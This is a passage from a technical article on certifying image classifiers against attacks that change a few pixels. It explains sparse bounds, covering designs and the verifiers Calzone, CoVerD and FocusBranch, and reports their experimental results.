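The L1-like shape without the box is a poor substitute for the hull, even though the two have almost the same volume when there are many pixels. It lets a single pixel move r times as far as its range permits, so the bound subtracts r times the largest drop. In the six-pixel example, the bound subtracts 3.6, which leaves a lower limit of −0.1, so the proof fails. In Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's tests with five or six changed pixels, this bound succeeded less often than the ordinary box bound, although the box has a far larger volume.

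### One bound for the whole ball is rarely enough

The sparse bound is exact for linear functions, but a network is not linear. The bounds for each hidden unit assume an attack on the r pixels that are worst for that unit, and these pixels differ between units. The final bound can therefore combine effects that no single attack on r pixels could produce.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen measured this loss with a one-pixel budget. For each of eight networks, they compared how many of the first 100 test images the sparse bound certified with how many an exact verifier had found to be robust. The label PGD marks networks trained against L-infinity attacks.

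| Images | Network | Classified correctly | Robust to any one-pixel change | Certified by the sparse bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 × 200, PGD | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST | ConvSmall | 98 | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST | ConvSmall, PGD | 94 | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST | ConvMed, PGD | 99 | 94 | 43 |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ConvSmall, PGD | 83 | 75 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ConvMed, PGD | 86 | 83 | 0 |
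| CIFAR-10 | ConvSmall, PGD | 70 | 61 | 0 |

The last four networks withstand every one-pixel attack on most images, but the bound certifies none of them. The remedy is to divide the L0 ball into smaller parts and bound each separately.

### Covering many pixel sets at once

Suppose the verifier lets the attacker change any pixels in a fixed set of 50, but no others. The limits are then much tighter than for all 784 pixels, and one proof covers all of the roughly 2.1 million ways to choose five pixels from the set. To certify the whole ball, the verifier needs a covering design, a collection of sets such that every group of r pixels lies inside at least one of them.

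With seven pixels and r = 2, there are 21 pairs, but these seven sets of three cover them all:

{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 7}, {3, 5, 6}

Each set contains three pairs, and no pair occurs twice, so seven sets cover all 21 pairs. This arrangement is called the Fano plane. With it, the verifier would need seven proofs with three free pixels each, instead of 21 proofs with two.

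Larger sets reduce the number of proofs dramatically. A covering of all five-pixel groups in an MNIST image needs at least

$$\binom{784}{5}\Big/\binom{k}{5}$$

sets of k pixels. That is about 1.15 million sets for k = 50, 32,000 for k = 100 and 960 for k = 200, compared with 2.4 × 10¹² groups of five. Real coverings need more than this minimum because their sets overlap, and the proof for a large set is more likely to fail.

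### Calzone and CoVerD

Calzone (Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen, SPLASH 2023) is a verifier that uses such coverings. For each set in the covering, it runs ordinary bound propagation with the pixels in the set free and all others fixed. If the proof fails, Calzone covers the failed set with smaller ones and tries again. If a set of exactly r pixels still fails, Calzone passes it to an exact solver.

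The solver uses mixed-integer linear programming (MILP). It represents each undecided ReLU by a variable that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. Once all these variables have values, the network is linear. The solver searches the combinations of values, ruling out many at a time, until it finds an attack or proves that none exists. With n undecided units there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, so Calzone uses the solver only as a last resort.

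The choice of set sizes determines the running time. Let t_k be the time to test a set of k pixels, q_k the chance that the test succeeds, and N(k, k′) the number of sets of size k′ needed to cover one of size k. If successes at different sizes were independent, the shortest expected time T(k) to settle a set would satisfy

$$T(k)=t_k+(1-q_k)\min_{r\le k'<k} N(k,k')\,T(k').$$

Calzone estimates success rates and times from randomly sampled sets. It then uses dynamic programming to choose each step down in size, solving the small cases first and building on them.

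*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced a successor, CoVerD, whose coverings contain sets of different sizes. Efficient geometric designs exist only for certain numbers of points, but such coverings can be made for other numbers by deleting points from a larger design. For example, removing pixel 7 from the seven sets of the Fano plane above leaves four sets of three and three sets of two, which still cover every pair of the remaining six pixels. CoVerD compares candidate coverings by predicting their set sizes and estimating the running time from those sizes.

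Both verifiers originally let the attacker change every pixel in a set at once, which is more than the budget r allows. For a set of 50 pixels, they had to rule out attacks that change all 50, even if r was 5. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen replaced the box bound within each set with the sparse bound. Proofs then succeed for larger sets, so the verifier needs fewer sets.

They tested the change at the largest budget that CoVerD's developers had tried on each network, using ten images per network, eight graphics processors and a limit of five hours per image. With the change, CoVerD ran between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16. On one network, the time for the first MNIST image with four changed pixels fell from 24 minutes to under four. Another image, with five changed pixels, had exceeded the five-hour limit in all three runs and now took 73 minutes. The gains were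 much smaller on ConvBig, the largest network, where the slowest image still took 216 minutes for three changed pixels, compared with about 250 before.

### FocusBranch: limiting the changes outside a set

Calzone and CoVerD always place all the changed pixels inside one set. FocusBranch, which Deng and colleagues published in November 2026, also works with weaker statements, such as "at least two of the five changed pixels are in this set". It describes each part of the L0 ball, called a node, by a set S and a level m. The node includes every attack that changes at most r − m pixels outside S. A node at level 0 is therefore the whole ball, while at level r all the changes fall inside S, as in CoVerD.

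The sparse bound is easy to adapt to a node. For a linear function, the worst attack in the node takes the m largest drops within S, then the r − m largest drops among all remaining pixels. In the six-pixel example, let S contain pixels 3 and 4 and let m be 1. One change must be in S, so the worst attack changes pixel 3, for a drop of 0.5, and pixel 1, for a drop of 1.8. The lower limit is 3.5 − 2.3 = 1.2, compared with 0.2 for the whole ball.

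If the bound fails, FocusBranch divides the node in one of two ways:

- **Shrinking the set.** If S has more than m pixels, a covering design replaces it with smaller sets that jointly contain every group of m pixels from S. For S = {1, 3, 7, 8} and m = 2, the sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} are enough.
- **Adding a pixel.** If S has exactly m pixels, each new node adds one more pixel to S and raises the level by one. In an image with eight pixels, the node with S = {1, 3} leads to six nodes, one for each other pixel.

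A node with S of size r and level r allows no further division. If its bound fails, the MILP solver decides it.

When the bound holds at a low level, FocusBranch avoids many later checks. Suppose r = 5 and the bound holds for the node with S = {17} and m = 1 on an MNIST image. That proof covers every attack that changes pixel 17, which includes about 15.5 billion groups of five pixels. FocusBranch also skips a pair of pixels if either pixel has already passed alone. If only 50 of the 784 single pixels fail, it checks 1,225 pairs instead of 306,936.

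To choose the starting level, a planner bounds a random sample of nodes at every level, records how often the bounds succeed and how long they take, and picks the level with the shortest predicted total time. On fully connected networks, in which each first-layer unit receives every pixel, it usually picks a level below r. On convolutional networks it almost always picks level r, where FocusBranch works much as CoVerD does with the sparse bound. Each unit in a convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the image, and a change that may fall anywhere can always land in that patch, so leaving even one change unrestricted gives loose bounds.

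### How many images can FocusBranch verify?

Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks with between 384 and 34,688 neurons. Eleven of them, with at most 4,504 neurons, classify MNIST or Fashion-MNIST images. The researchers tested each of these eleven on 100 images, with limits of three to six changed pixels. They allowed 30 minutes per image on a server with four graphics processors.

They excluded misclassified images, and any image with a known attack within the budget. Most of the known attacks came from a search with σ-zero, and others from earlier verification runs. The remaining cases are candidates for a proof, and the percentages that Deng and colleagues report are shares of these candidates. Dividing by all 1,100 pairs of network and image gives certified accuracy as other methods report it:

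| Pixels changed | Candidates | Verified by CoVerD with the sparse bound | Verified by FocusBranch | Certified accuracy with FocusBranch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 940 | 940 | 85.5% |
| 4 | 849 | 782 | 839 | 76.3% |
| 5 | 740 | 375 | 641 | 58.3% |
| 6 | 646 | 131 | 367 | 33.4% |

The candidates also set an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since every other image is misclassified or has a known attack. On these images, the networks' average robust accuracy is exactly 85.5% for three pixels, between 58.3% and 67.3% for five, and between 33.4% and 58.7% for six. The uncertainty at six pixels differs greatly between networks. FocusBranch verified 55 of 62 candidates on one MNIST network and 4 of 47 on a Fashion-MNIST network.

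The original CoVerD, with the box bound, verified only 100 of the 740 candidates at five pixels, just one of them on a fully connected network. Its original experiments allowed five hours per image, so a 30-minute limit puts it at a disadvantage.

FocusBranch also uses the hardware better by bounding hundreds or thousands of nodes in one batch. To separate the effect of batching from that of the new way of dividing the ball, Deng and colleagues repeated the tests at five and six pixels on one GPU without batching. They also included the two remaining networks at three pixels. FocusBranch then verified 292 cases on fully connected networks, compared with 197 for CoVerD with the sparse bound. On convolutional networks, FocusBranch verified 140 cases and CoVerD verified 155. The new division therefore accounts for much of the gain on fully connected networks, while the gain on convolutional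 networks comes mainly from batching.

Both kinds of division contribute. On one fully connected network with five changed pixels, FocusBranch verified 61 of 70 candidates, compared with 56 when it only shrank sets and 49 when it only added pixels. Of the successful proofs, 93% did not use the exact solver. When used alone on the whole problem, the solver verified no cases on convolutional networks and 1,245 on fully connected networks, where FocusBranch verified 1,599.

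The evidence for colour images is very limited. Deng and colleagues tested a network with 4,852 neurons on ten CIFAR-10 images, at a budget of three pixels. Because σ-zero counts channel values rather than pixels, they screened these images with attacks that an earlier verifier had found. The network classified nine images correctly, and five of those had no known attack. FocusBranch verified four of the five.

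### What stands in the way of larger networks?

On the network with 34,688 neurons, FocusBranch verified eight of nine candidates at three pixels, but it took 13 minutes on average and relied heavily on the MILP solver. With a comparable pixel budget, verification took an average of 13 seconds or less on MNIST networks with up to 4,504 neurons. The ResNet-50 that Cohen and colleagues used on ImageNet is much larger, computing millions of values per image.

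Depth makes the problem worse, because each layer of ReLUs adds its own error to the limits. Tighter lines around each ReLU would help, and some verifiers adjust the slopes of those lines to suit each problem. But FocusBranch would have to repeat the adjustment for an enormous number of nodes. When Deng and colleagues replaced the MILP solver with α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, FocusBranch became ten times slower on average on their smallest network.

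Larger images also multiply the number of cases. A 224 × 224 photograph has about 2 × 10¹³ groups of three pixels, and covering them with sets of 100 pixels takes at least 130 million sets. Covering every group of five pixels takes at least about 3.5 × 10¹³ sets. Colour makes verification harder still, because changing three pixels can alter nine values. Voting defences avoid these obstacles because their proofs don't require analysing the network's internals.

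### Training a network to be verifiable

Two networks can be equally hard to attack but differ greatly in how easily a verifier can handle them. Deng and colleagues took a fully connected MNIST network with 1,000 neurons, which its makers had trained against L-infinity attacks, and retrained it for the L0 setting with a certified training procedure. Such procedures use limits from bound propagation in the training loss, so the network learns weights for which those limits are tight. The table gives the results on the same 100 images:

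| Pixels changed | Original: candidates | Original: verified | Retrained: candidates | Retrained: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91 | 91 | 89 | 89 |
| 4 | 82 | 81 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 68 | 47 | 70 | 61 |
| 6 | 59 | 13 | 60 | 29 |

Retraining more than doubled the number of robustness proofs at six pixels but hardly changed the number of images without a known attack. It seems to have done more to make the network easier to analyse than to make it harder to attack. In this small sample of 100 images, the original network classified 99 correctly and the retrained network classified all of them correctly.

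Training against L-infinity attacks can also help verification, even though it never includes large changes to single pixels. On the smaller convolutional MNIST network, it raised the number of images that the sparse bound alone certified against one-pixel changes from 36 to 57, but lowered the number classified correctly from 98 to 94. For six-pixel changes, it raised the number of images FocusBranch verified from 49 to 55.

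Deng and colleagues used a certified training procedure that works only for fully connected networks. The convolutional networks they tested were therefore not trained for the L0 bound, and it is unknown how much that training would help them.
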